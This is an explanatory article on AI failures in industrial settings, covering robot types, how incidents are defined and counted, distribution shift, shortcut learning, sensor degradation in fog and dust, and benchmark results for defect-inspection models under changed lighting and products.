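# AI failures in industry and the workplace, and what incident data show about accident trends

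## What counts as an AI failure at work

Artificial intelligence (AI) now steers haul trucks in mines, picks and packs goods in warehouses, checks products for defects, writes software and handles office accounts. Unlike older automation, most of these systems have a learned component, a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data by machine learning instead of writing it out as rules. A learned component can handle situations too varied to cover with written rules, but it can fail when conditions differ from those its makers built and tested it for. Some of these failures have hurt people, damaged goods or destroyed data.

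AI failures at work are hard to count because everyday terms cover several different kinds of machine. "Robot" causes the most confusion. *Robotics in the Workplace*, an overview from NIOSH, the US government's institute for research on occupational safety, applies the word to machines that do anything from driving cars to performing surgery.

### Four kinds of system

A preprogrammed robot repeats fixed movements and uses no learned component to decide what to do. Typically, a worker teaches it the task with a portable control device (a teach pendant), and the controller then replays the movements. Hackaday's short history, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, describes most industrial robots as simple arms that "strictly execute" their program, whatever is in the way. Such a robot can have sensors, such as a switch that trips when the arm reaches the end of its travel, without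 being a learned system. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, describes a preprogrammed robot's movements as predictable as long as the items and the surroundings stay constant. Even then, a complex program can contain rare movements that surprise workers.

A machine with learned perception also has a model that turns sensor readings into decisions, such as which item to grip, where its edges lie, or whether a weld is sound. Its arm may be identical to that of a preprogrammed machine at the next station, so a factory visitor or someone filling in an injury form could easily confuse the two.

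Autonomous vehicles on work sites include driverless mine trucks, forklifts and the mobile robots that carry goods around warehouses. "Autonomous" means only that nobody is driving, however the vehicle perceives its surroundings. Without any machine learning, an older laser-guided vehicle can follow a mapped route and stop when a scanner detects an object. Where vehicles share the floor with people, obstacle detection has to provide much of the protection that a fence provides around a robot arm.

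Software agents have no body. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, the handbook for a public collection of reported AI harms, reserve the term for systems that carry out consequential, multi-step work through tools, permissions or delegated authority. Deleting files, modifying code and initiating transactions would all qualify. A system does not qualify just because it has access to a tool or because its vendor calls it "agentic".

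Official schemes mostly classify robots by how close they come to people. NIOSH distinguishes traditional robots in cages, service robots that assist workers, and collaborative robots that interact with workers directly. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) classes about three quarters of its insurance claims as collaborative because the robot was used in an application, such as assembly, material handling or welding, that counts as collaborative under an international safety standard. The label doesn't imply intelligence, since a robot can meet that description with no learned component.

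### From sensor to safeguard

In a hypothetical packing cell, cartons arrive on a conveyor with a camera above it, and a robot arm lifts each carton into a crate. A fence surrounds the arm, and its only gate has an interlock, a switch that cuts power to the arm when the gate opens.

For every carton, the camera sends an image to a learned model, which the supplier trained on many photographs of cartons. The model returns a position and a grip point. The controller, which is ordinary software, converts these into joint movements and drives the motors. The interlock responds only to the gate. It is a safeguard, meaning a protective measure outside the learned component, like the fence or an emergency stop button.

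A failure can start at the camera, when dust settles on the lens or low sun through a loading door washes out half the picture. Engineers call sensing brittle when it works in normal conditions but fails abruptly under dust, glare, rain, dirt or unusual objects. Faulty sensors also endanger people because, as OSHA points out, someone has to go in and repair or replace them.

The model may also be wrong even when the image is perfect. Suppose a customer switches from brown cartons to glossy pouches, and the model starts placing its grip points on reflections. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. A single carton that arrives with a balloon tied to it is an edge case, a rare situation that training and testing covered poorly or not at all. In either case, the model may return a grip point that looks just like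 a correct one, and later stages of the system may not detect the error.

A simple controller acts on whatever coordinates it receives, and it can add errors of its own. If somebody knocks the camera bracket, the arm may miss every carton by four centimetres even though the model reads each image correctly. A more carefully designed controller would reject grip points that lie off the conveyor, or limit the arm's speed and force.

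The gate's interlock does not depend on the model, so a bad grip point normally crushes a carton without hurting anyone. That holds only while the interlock works and people enter through the gate. According to Hackaday, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, was crushed to death by a robot arm in 1981 after climbing over a safety fence. Unhooking the fence would have disconnected the robot's power. The protection also fails if someone tapes down a switch, or shuts the gate and restarts the arm while a colleague is still inside.

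The arm in a cell like this can strike someone only if it moves while a person is within reach. A learned component can contribute to both conditions. It can move the arm wrongly, or it can perform badly and drop cartons, causing jams that send people through the gate. This second route deserves more attention than it usually gets, because many robot deaths happen during intervention even without any AI. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found that maintenance was under way in 24 of 41 deaths. The records described the task in 17 of those 24, and in 12 of those 17 it was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

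Software agents have a similar chain. Files, messages and web pages replace the camera image, the model chooses the next step, and the tools it can call replace the controller and arm. The safeguards are permissions, approval steps and backups, so an agent that can delete anything and has no backup is roughly like a packing cell without a fence.

### Accidents, incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which a system caused or nearly caused harm. An accident is an incident that caused injury, death or material damage, and a near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. These definitions are broad, and the organisations that record incidents narrow them in different ways.

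Aviation treats accidents and incidents as separate classes. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out but an accident if it burns them. The OECD uses "AI incident" only for actual harm. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" led to that harm, and calls an event that could plausibly have done so an "AI hazard". Atherton and McGregor accept both harm and near harm as incidents, but near harm counts only if something independent of the system prevented the outcome. A robot behaving dangerously therefore counts if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

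The same event can count as different things under different definitions. If a technician opens the gate and leans in while the packing arm is swinging towards it, and the interlock stops the arm a hand's breadth away, a site safety officer would log a near miss. Under the OECD's definition, the event is at most a hazard. The AI Incident Database would probably leave it out if its editors regarded the interlock as a built-in safeguard working as intended. A collection that excludes such events will therefore contain few cases in which safeguards protected someone, however common those cases are.

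The rule that decides which events count is called a case definition, a term from epidemiology. A count also needs a measure of exposure, or opportunity for harm, such as hours run, miles driven or hours worked near a machine. Ten injuries a year would be alarming across fifty packing cells but unremarkable across fifty thousand. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) suggest combining the case definition and exposure in one question, "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the timeframe. For the invented cell, the question might be "Among workers who enter cells with camera-guided arms, how many does an arm strike per year?" Writing out the question exposes choices that a total alone hides, such as whether to include temporary staff or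 count bruises.

Even a good question can get a skewed answer because of coverage bias, a systematic difference between the events that happen and the events that a source records. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based collections over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English.

### Three degrees of AI involvement

Suppose someone does get hurt in the packing cell. The learned component may have played any of three parts.

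The model may have erred. For example, it misidentifies the edge of a heavy carton as its centre, and the carton slips from the robot's gripper in mid-swing and lands on a worker outside the fence.

The AI system may also have worked as designed, but in a situation the design did not fit. For example, a technician might bypass the safety interlock to clear a jam and lean over the conveyor. The model, which was not designed to recognise people, correctly locates the next carton, and the robot arm hits the technician while reaching for it.

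Finally, the AI may have been present in the cell without contributing to the injury. For example, a colleague might move the arm manually from the teach pendant, with the camera and model switched off, and pin the technician against the fence.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More training images might have prevented the dropped carton, but they would not have protected the technician at the conveyor, who needed a working interlock or a system that could detect people. The injury from the pendant is a matter of ordinary machine safety.

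Atherton and McGregor use a but-for test, under which a harm counts only if it probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The dropped carton easily passes. The technician at the conveyor is a harder case because the answer depends on what is taken away. If a fixed program replaced only the model, the arm might well still hit the technician, but it could not if the whole cell were removed. The guide counts sensors, mechanical parts and human operators as possible parts of an "AI system", which favours the second reading, but it also requires that the AI component itself be causally implicated. Careful editors could disagree about this case. The OECD's wording, "directly or indirectly", seems more likely to include it.

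Injury records rarely allow such tests. Most recorded robot injuries involve preprogrammed machines. Layne judged that most of the US deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, and Suresh and colleagues found fixed-base robots in 87% of the Ohio claims. The Ohio figure is weaker evidence because an arm with a camera and a learned model can also have a fixed base, though few factories used such arms for most of the period from 2001 to 2020. A rise or fall in robot injuries therefore mostly reflects accidents with preprogrammed machines rather than AI failures.

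The same records seldom show whether a learned component was involved. The US coding system Layne used had no injury code exclusive to robots, so Layne had to search written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and the records for about a quarter of the deaths found did not give even the type of robot. Investigators in Washington State also rely on keyword searches, according to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*. In Ohio, each claim came with one to three sentences of description. Reviewers coded whether the robot was mobile, collaborative, caged and powered, but had no category for learned software. For 55% of claims they could not tell whether there had been a cage, so the descriptions are unlikely to mention a learned model.

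The data may improve somewhat. Starting with data for 2023, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a new code for contributing factors, "Autonomous or robotic system failure". Judging by its title, the code will still group a preprogrammed arm with a broken part with a vehicle that misread its surroundings. It also seems to fit accidents where a component made an error better than those where the component worked as designed but in the wrong situation.

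No single kind of evidence fills these gaps. Theory can explain why a component that passed its tests fails later, but it gives no accident rate. Controlled tests measure how often a system or its human supervisor errs, but only under conditions the experimenter chose. Accident investigators can trace one event from sensor to safeguard and establish how far AI was involved, but they tend to pick severe cases. Regulators' records and insurance claims cover many more injuries in far less detail, and the claims include minor injuries. Statistical comparisons between workplaces with more and fewer robots can detect injuries that robots prevented, which never enter any record, but they usually cannot separate learned systems from preprogrammed ones. AI incident databases are the only source designed to collect AI failures as such. They can show that a kind of failure has happened and how it unfolded,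 but their raw totals depend on how much AI is used and how much attention reporters give it, as well as on how often it causes harm.

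## Why learned systems fail after deployment

To train a vision model for a packing cell, a supplier uses examples that each pair an input x, such as a camera image, with a correct answer y, such as "sound" or "defective". In theory, these examples come from a probability distribution P(x,y), which describes how often each combination of image and answer occurs. Once the cell is running, its examples come from a second distribution, Q(x,y). Ordinary machine learning assumes that P and Q are the same, but in a factory they seldom stay the same for long, because packaging changes, lamps age and customers alter their orders.

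### Three ways the data can change

The distribution P(x,y) factors as either P(y|x)P(x) or P(x|y)P(y), where the bar means "given". *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on educational software, uses these factors to distinguish three kinds of distribution shift.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between input and answer, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, when the packing cell switched from brown cartons to glossy pouches, the correct grip point for any given image did not change, but the model began receiving images unlike those it had learned from.

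In label shift, the proportion of each label, P(y), changes, but items with a given label look the same as before. For example, the share of a foundry's castings with cracks may rise from 1% to 10% in a bad month, though the cracks look no different. Factories can also create this shift when they collect training data. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) describes how a factory with limited storage may keep only images of defects, because they matter most, even though most of its products are sound.

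Suppose an inspection model flags 95% of defective parts and 5% of sound ones. In a test set where half the parts are defective, 95% of its alarms are correct. On a production line where one part in a hundred is defective, only about 16% are correct, because false alarms (0.05 × 0.99) far outnumber true ones (0.95 × 0.01). The model's error rates are unchanged, but inspectors who keep finding nothing wrong may start passing flagged parts without a proper check.

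Label shift is the easiest of the three to correct. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) showed how to estimate the new mix from the model's predictions and known error rates, without new labels. If the model above starts flagging 14% of parts, the defect rate must be about 10%, since 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14. The calculation fails if the defects start to look different.

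In concept drift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, a customer might tighten its specification, so that a scratch that passed in March is a defect in April. An ageing sensor can have the same effect. If an oven thermometer gradually starts to read three degrees high, the same reading means a cooler oven than before. *What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of learning on small devices, attributes this sensor drift to ageing, temperature variations and mechanical stress.

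Real changes often mix these types, and it can be hard to tell which has occurred. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) followed an anomaly detector on an industrial testbed over several years. Resetting the alarm threshold of a model trained on 2015 data could limit false alarms in 2017. When resetting didn't help enough, the researchers inferred that the testbed itself had changed and that retraining was more reliable.

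### What a good test score leaves open

Suppliers usually split their examples at random, train on one part and measure the error rate on the other. This gives a fair estimate of the error rate under P. Now let α be the share of inputs in use that are of a kind P never produces. The error rate in use is then

(1 − α) × (error on familiar inputs) + α × (error on new inputs).

The test estimates only the error rate on familiar inputs. If that rate is 1% and the share of unfamiliar inputs in use, α, is 5%, the overall error rate could be anything from 0.95% to 5.95%, and the test result is equally consistent with both extremes. This range assumes, generously, that familiar inputs occur in the same proportions in use as in the test.

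*Autoware in Construction* (Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting open-source driving software to a large dump truck. A standard lidar detector in that software recognises only cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, but a construction site also has excavators, cones, rocks and earth banks.

Reweighting the training data can in principle correct for covariate shift, provided that the training distribution P covers everything in the deployment distribution Q. If pouches are rare in training but common in use, each pouch example can count for more, with a weight of Q(x)/P(x). Where P(x) is zero, there is no example to weight. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, give the example of a heart-failure dataset that includes only men, which no weighting can make representative of women. Chen and Xia (2026),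 in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, state more formally that the training distribution leaves the relation between input and answer undefined outside the region P covers, so no amount of training data is enough to estimate it there.

Having few training examples of an item is nearly as bad as having none. Suppose 10 of 10,000 training images show pouches and the rest show cartons, while half the items in use are pouches. Reweighting the images to match this mix gives each pouch image a weight of 500 and each carton image a weight of about 0.5. By the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the effective sample size is then about 40. In a synthetic experiment with little overlap between the two distributions, *Mandoline* (2021) found that a reweighted estimate could be worse than an uncorrected one.

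Chen and Xia bound the error when coverage is incomplete by pairing new inputs with nearby training inputs and comparing their labels. But this requires labelled examples from Q, which a supplier seldom has before delivery. Testing on data from a second site helps, but Dockès and colleagues warn that independently collected datasets can share the same bias. For example, two factories may both have sent the supplier only clean, well-lit pictures.

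### Shortcuts, arbitrary choices and confident errors

Suppose a model is trained to tell full cartons from empty ones, and in every training image the full cartons are on the left side of the conveyor and the empty ones on the right. The model could separate them by shape or by position, and either rule would score perfectly on any test set drawn from the same images. If the factory then swaps the two sides, the shape rule still works but the position rule is wrong every time. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives a mathematical example with this structure, in which nothing in the available data can distinguish the good rule from the bad one.

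Neural networks can learn to classify objects by their position in an image. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images where each shape appeared only in certain corners. The network did well on similar images but did no better than random guessing once position no longer indicated the shape. They call a rule a shortcut if it works on test data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They also discuss a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, and relied on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Similarly, a factory that photographed all its defective parts on the same laboratory bench would risk training a network to recognize the bench instead of the defects.

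Models trained in the same way can have different faults, even when their scores on ordinary tests are nearly identical. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and other chance elements of training. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, and a model's ordinary score did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated images. In a smaller experiment with ten models for retinal images, accuracy also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training.

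A learning problem is underspecified when the training data and the test together do not determine which of many equally good models the training process will return. More data of the same kind would not necessarily narrow the choice. In a factory, a retrained model may therefore match its predecessor's test score but behave differently when the camera lens gets dirty. A safety case based on the old model's field record does not automatically apply to the new one.

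These errors are more dangerous because models often remain confident when they meet unfamiliar inputs. A classifier usually computes a score for each answer and converts the scores into confidences. With two answers, the confidence in the winner is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the scores, so a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, so the network computes a function made up of linear pieces. Far enough from the training data in almost any direction, a single piece applies, and the gap between the scores keeps growing with distance. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that such networks almost always become highly confident far from the training data.

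The theorem applies less directly to cameras, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. Still, it removes any general reason to expect low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. A model that relies on a shortcut can also be confidently wrong about an ordinary image.

### Rare situations and large fleets

Some situations are missing from the training and test data just because they are rare. Suppose one arises on average once in 10,000 machine-hours, independently and at a constant rate. The chance of not meeting it in T hours of testing is e^(−T/10,000). For 5,000 hours that is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, so even a test programme that long would probably miss the situation. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 30,000 hours.

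After launch, a fleet of 200 machines, each running 5,000 hours a year, accumulates a million hours annually. If a situation arises once every 10,000 hours, the manufacturer can expect the fleet to meet it about 100 times a year, or roughly twice a week, though not every encounter will cause a failure or hurt someone. A customer with one machine could easily go a year without seeing the problem.

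Edge cases also come in more than one kind. If fifty different situations each arise once in 10,000 hours, a 5,000-hour test misses about thirty of them, and the fleet encounters one or another about 5,000 times a year. Fixing each problem as it appears reduces the total only slowly, because each fix removes just a fiftieth of it.

Real hazards tend to cluster, contrary to the assumption that they occur at a constant rate. Dust storms, cold snaps and seasonal packaging affect many machines at once. Five thousand hours of testing at one site in one summer may therefore be almost certain to miss a winter hazard.

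Engineers can stage or simulate rare events instead of waiting for them. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) released software with 94 routines that add faults such as cracked lenses, fog and lost data to recorded camera, lidar and radar signals. This makes testing for known hazards far more efficient, but the tests would include an unusual hazard, such as a balloon tied to a carton, only if somebody had thought of it.

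### How dust, rain and glass disrupt sensing

Sensors can fail without being broken. Possenti and colleagues relate their categories to two safety standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers equipment that malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as built but does not perform well enough in the circumstances. Low sun shining into a camera falls under ISO 21448, and a maintenance check that looks only for defective parts would miss it.

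Fog scatters away part of the light travelling from an object to a camera and adds stray light in its place. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, uses the standard formula, in which the share of an object's light that gets through is e^(−βd), where d is the distance and β the density of the fog. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which 2% of an object's contrast remains. If visibility is 100 metres, about 38% of the contrast remains at 25 metres and 14% at 50 metres. Doubling the density halves the distance at which an object fades to any given contrast. A vehicle that can see just far enough to stop in time can therefore lose that ability when the fog thickens.

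A water droplet on a camera lens bends light and, according to *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), acts as an unwanted lens that blurs part of the picture. Mud blocks part of the picture. Glare from low sun or a welding arc can push pixels to their maximum value, and no software can then recover the detail.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures how long their reflections take to return. It does not need daylight, but its pulses have to cross any dust or fog twice. In the fog described above, if the laser light fades at the same rate, only about 2% of it survives the round trip to an object 50 metres away, before allowing for the spreading of the reflection. Particles near the sensor also reflect light back to it. *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) reports a tunnel test in which a vehicle treated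 a dust cloud as a wall and tried to steer around it, even though the cloud stayed a constant distance ahead.

Lidar settings can greatly affect how well a sensor sees through dust. A lidar pulse often produces several echoes, and Otsuki and colleagues found that keeping the strongest one filled the image with dust, while keeping the last one preserved more of the ground and objects behind it. They also filtered out faint echoes, because dust returned weaker signals than the cones and mannequin behind it. This filter needed a separate threshold for each sensor, since different models measure brightness on different scales. Keeping the last echo doesn't help when a dust cloud is thick enough to absorb the whole pulse, because no signal returns from the objects behind it.

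Glass and glossy film cause problems for lidar even in clean air. A matt carton scatters laser light in all directions, so some of it returns to the sensor. Shiny film on a pallet acts more like a mirror and reflects most of the light elsewhere, but if it faces the sensor squarely, the reflection can saturate the receiver. Clear glass lets most of the light through. *Locating Transparent Objects to Millimetre Accuracy* (2019) puts the reflected share at only about 8%, counting both surfaces. The lidar may then report the wall behind a glass door and leave the door off the map.

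Radar works much better in fog. *FogDrive* gives the wavelength of a common vehicle radar as about 4 millimetres, at least a hundred times the width of a fog droplet, so the waves pass through with negligible loss. The long wavelength also limits the detail radar can provide. In field tests described in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026), radar detected obstacles more reliably than cameras but could merge two nearby objects into one. At a railway crossing this hardly matters, since either object is a reason to stop the train. In a warehouse, radar might merge a person with the parked forklift next to them and fail to detect the person. Repeated reflections from metal surroundings can also make radar detect objects that aren't there, and water or dirt on the radar's cover weakens its signal.

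### Why redundant sensors fail together

If a camera and a lidar each miss a person once in 1,000 encounters, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million. If instead each is perfect in clear air but misses 10% of people in heavy dust, which is present 1% of the time, each still misses one person in 1,000 overall. But both miss the same person in about one encounter in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), which is 100 times the rate you get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

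Researchers disagree about how realistic the first calculation is. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defends approximate independence because different sensors make different mistakes. In bad weather, it argues, a camera might miss an object while a lidar detects one that is not there. That is reasonable for light fog or snow, but a dense cloud can blind both, and both may miss a clean pane of glass. Software can also cause the sensors' errors to coincide. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that the errors of separate neural networks were correlated, and concluded that designers cannot assume independence even when the networks use different data. Its experiments did not cover sensors as different as cameras and radar, so they do not show how large the problem is for those combinations.

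A working sensor may not help if the software ignores its data. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes a simulated collision in which the radar had correctly located the car ahead. The driver-assistance software gave priority to the camera and ignored the car because the camera model's confidence was 49.9%, below the 50% threshold for leading vehicles.

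Sensor alignment is another shared weakness. To combine data from two sensors, software needs the exact direction each one points. Vibration and heat can gradually shift a bracket while each sensor's data still look normal. According to Otsuki and colleagues, alignment is harder on large construction vehicles because crews often dismantle them for transport and must then realign the sensors on a site that may have no flat ground.

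### Needless stops and missed people

A detector has to turn uncertain evidence into a decision to stop or continue. With a lower threshold for stopping, it misses fewer people but stops more often for dust, shadows and loose plastic. Otsuki and colleagues encountered this trade-off in the step that separates ground from obstacles. One group of settings classified uneven ground as an obstacle, and another classified rocks as ground.

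In principle, a machine should stop when p, the probability that a person is in the way, is greater than C/(C + M), where C is the loss from a needless stop and M is the loss from hitting someone. If M is 100,000 times C, the machine should stop when p is above about 0.001%. But few models give reliable probabilities at that level, and a confidently wrong model could put p below any usable threshold even when someone is there.

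Even a low error rate can cause frequent failures when a system makes many decisions. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a false alarm in one picture in 10,000 would cause 3.6 needless stops an hour. Designers can make the system wait until several pictures agree, but a machine moving at 5 metres per second would travel 2.5 metres during a half-second wait, leaving it less distance in which to stop.

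Better sensing can reduce both missed obstacles and false ones. In *GlassGuard*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) formally require a robot's map to mark all real glass as occupied and never mark free space as occupied. With the same camera inputs, their system covered 82% of the glass, compared with at most 61% for the alternatives they tested, and produced 5 to 17 times fewer false obstacles per frame.

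Needless stops also endanger workers because, like jams, they send people into the machine's path. They give managers a reason to reduce the system's sensitivity, since lost production is visible every day, while the extra risk to a worker may not show for years.

### Remedies and their limits

Drift monitoring compares recent data with the training data and raises an alarm when they diverge. It suits gradual changes, such as a dimming lamp, but is much less useful for a single odd carton, which hardly affects the statistics. Concept drift may also go unnoticed until someone checks the answers, because the inputs can still look normal. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) notes that arbitrary changes in complex data may be impossible to detect or correct without further assumptions.

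An alarm does not identify the remedy. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that retraining the model on recent data, the obvious response, makes it fit corrupted data if the fault lies further upstream. If a lens is dirty, for example, someone should clean it. The paper recommends alerting staff or returning to an earlier model when the evidence does not support retraining.

Abstention means letting the model decline to answer. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that comes to dominate the prediction as inputs move far from the training data. Another method compares several separately trained models and abstains when they disagree. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of their 50 classifiers disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images but on 51% of images showing objects in unusual settings.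 Neither method catches errors on inputs that look familiar, such as those caused by a shortcut that all the models have learned. The machine also needs a safe fallback when the model abstains. A packing arm can usually pause, but a forklift with a raised load may have no equally simple option.

Operating limits restrict a machine to conditions in which it has performed well, and they can be adjustable. For example, *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) presents a model that predicts how rain and fog reduce the detection of pedestrians by lidar and radar, so that a vehicle can adapt its driving. But the machine has to recognise that it has reached a limit, and a dust cloud from a passing truck may arrive faster than anyone can respond. The limits must also cover the right hazard, because a rule about visibility does not address wet haul roads.

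Independent safeguards do not require anyone to foresee how the model will fail. If the fleet's 100 encounters a year all led to dangerous movements, and an interlock failed once in every 1,000 times it was needed, a dangerous movement would get past the interlock about once in ten years. This makes such a safeguard the strongest of these remedies where a fence or gate is practical. The calculation assumes that the model's errors and the interlock's failures are unrelated, but workers have a reason to tape down the gate switch if the model keeps causing jams. Where vehicles rely on obstacle detection instead of a fence or gate, the same dust that affects the main lidar can also affect a laser safety scanner.

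## Controlled tests of machines and of the people who supervise them

In a controlled test, researchers change one condition, such as the lighting, and compare a system's scores before and after. They know exactly what changed and what the right answer was, which accident investigators rarely know. A test can show how badly a robot performs when someone moves its camera, but not how often that happens in a factory.

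### Inspection under changed lighting

For years the usual test for inspection models was MVTec AD, a 2019 image set covering 15 kinds of product and material. A model trains only on images of sound items, because nobody can collect every possible defect in advance, and must then flag whatever looks abnormal. The best models now get almost perfect scores. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained a leading model and obtained an AUROC of 99.7%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen defective item gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 50% is chance.

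The same design, retrained on a newer dataset called MVTec AD 2, scored only 63.4%. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 8,000 images from eight harder inspection tasks. Some objects are transparent or overlap, some products vary a great deal even when free of defects, and some defects are extremely small. Lighting also varies across the test images.

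Changed lighting explains little of the 36-point difference. When Liang and Osorio Rivera scored each lighting condition separately, the model scored only 68% under the regular lighting. Underexposure lowered the score by a further 4 points, and overexposure didn't lower it. Other changes lowered it by less than 3 points on average, although one of them cut the score for locating defects from 33% to about 24%. These differences are rough, since there were only 4 to 12 defect-free images of each product per condition. Most of the fall seems to come from harder products and subtler defects.

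A 2025 contest on the same dataset better isolated the effect of lighting by using two hidden test sets that show the same scenes (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025, *From Benchmarks to Reality*). One set uses the training lighting, while the other draws at random from four to six lighting conditions per product, including the training one. Models have to mark the defective pixels, and the organisers score them by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where precision, P, is the share of marked pixels that are defective and recall, R, is the share of defective pixels that the model marked. The table adds a method from *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026).

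| Method | F1, regular lighting | F1, mixed lighting | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSFlow, baseline | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
| EfficientAD, baseline | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| ISVL, 2025 winner | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |
| SuperADD, May 2026 | 57.4% | 54.4% | 5% |

Newer models have therefore eliminated most of the performance loss caused by changed lighting on this test, though the mixed set understates every loss somewhat because it includes images with familiar lighting. SuperADD multiplies the pixel values of its training images by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 to imitate longer and shorter exposures. This method would probably help less if a lamp moved and cast shadows in new places.

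The scores are still low. A model loses points for outlining a scratch badly even when it finds it, so an F1 of 57% does not mean that 43% of defects escape. Scores also vary widely around the average, depending on the product. Under mixed lighting, SuperADD's score fell only from 88% to 86% on fabric, but from 12% to 0.4% on cans. Roming and colleagues note that the can defects in the public test images are barely visible to the human eye.

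AUROC can also fail to reveal the problem that a factory would notice first. A production line needs a fixed threshold above which it rejects an item. In *ShiftSplit-AD*, Muhamath (2026) set that threshold so that a model wrongly rejected 5% of sound bottles. When random noise was added to the images of those bottles, the model rejected all of them. With noise added to the images of defective bottles too, the AUROC was still about 73%, because the noise raised the scores of both groups but defective bottles still tended to score higher.

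This collapse was not typical, since the same noise lowered the average AUROC on four other products by only about 0.1 points. Muhamath's remedy, a filter that discounts abnormalities spread across the whole image, brought false rejects of bottles back down to 5%. But on clean images of the four other products, it cut the average AUROC from 99% to 91%, because real defects can also be spread out. A factory that installed such a filter to stop false alarms could ship more defective goods.

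The background of an image can affect how well a method detects defects. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) kept the products and defects of MVTec AD but replaced the backgrounds with random textures. Scores fell by 1.7 to 16 points, depending on the method, and the ranking of the methods sometimes changed.

### New products and new batches

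Changing the product can lower a model's score far more than changing the lighting. Liang and Osorio Rivera took a model trained on one large collection of industrial products and tested it on two others without adapting it. It scored 69% on MVTec AD and 51%, close to chance, on VisA, a set of twelve products. After they retrained about 5% of the model's parameters on images of defect-free examples of the new products, the scores rose to 98% and 94%. This retraining takes little computation, but the two training sets contain 3,629 and 8,659 images, which a factory may not have on the first day of a new product.

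In *SPARC*, Han, Chu and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer images. They assumed that staff could check up to eight sound items from a new lot before the line inspected the rest. Their method divides each image into small patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, f. For every position in the image, it calculates the average, μ, of the sound items' lists and the directions in which those lists differ. It then replaces f with f − P(f − μ), where P keeps only the part of a difference that lies in those directions. Eight images give at most seven such directions, because their differences from the average sum to zero.

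On MVTec AD 2, this correction raised the AUROC of PatchCore, an older and widely used detector, from 68.7% to 83.6%. PatchCore gained only 2 points on images of aero-engine blades taken under changed conditions, but a detector built on a much larger vision model gained more than 14 points on both datasets. On VisA, whose test images include no deliberate shift in conditions, the correction produced small gains in some cases and small losses in others. The method assumes that differences among defect-free items are harmless, so it also partly removes any defect that looks like one of those differences. It also requires someone to check a few items by hand whenever conditions change.

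*Prototype-Guided Dynamic Domain Modulation and a Large-Scale Multi-SKU Benchmark* (2026) splits images of 48 shampoo-bottle variants by product instead of at random, so a model trains on 38 variants and the other 10 appear only in the test.

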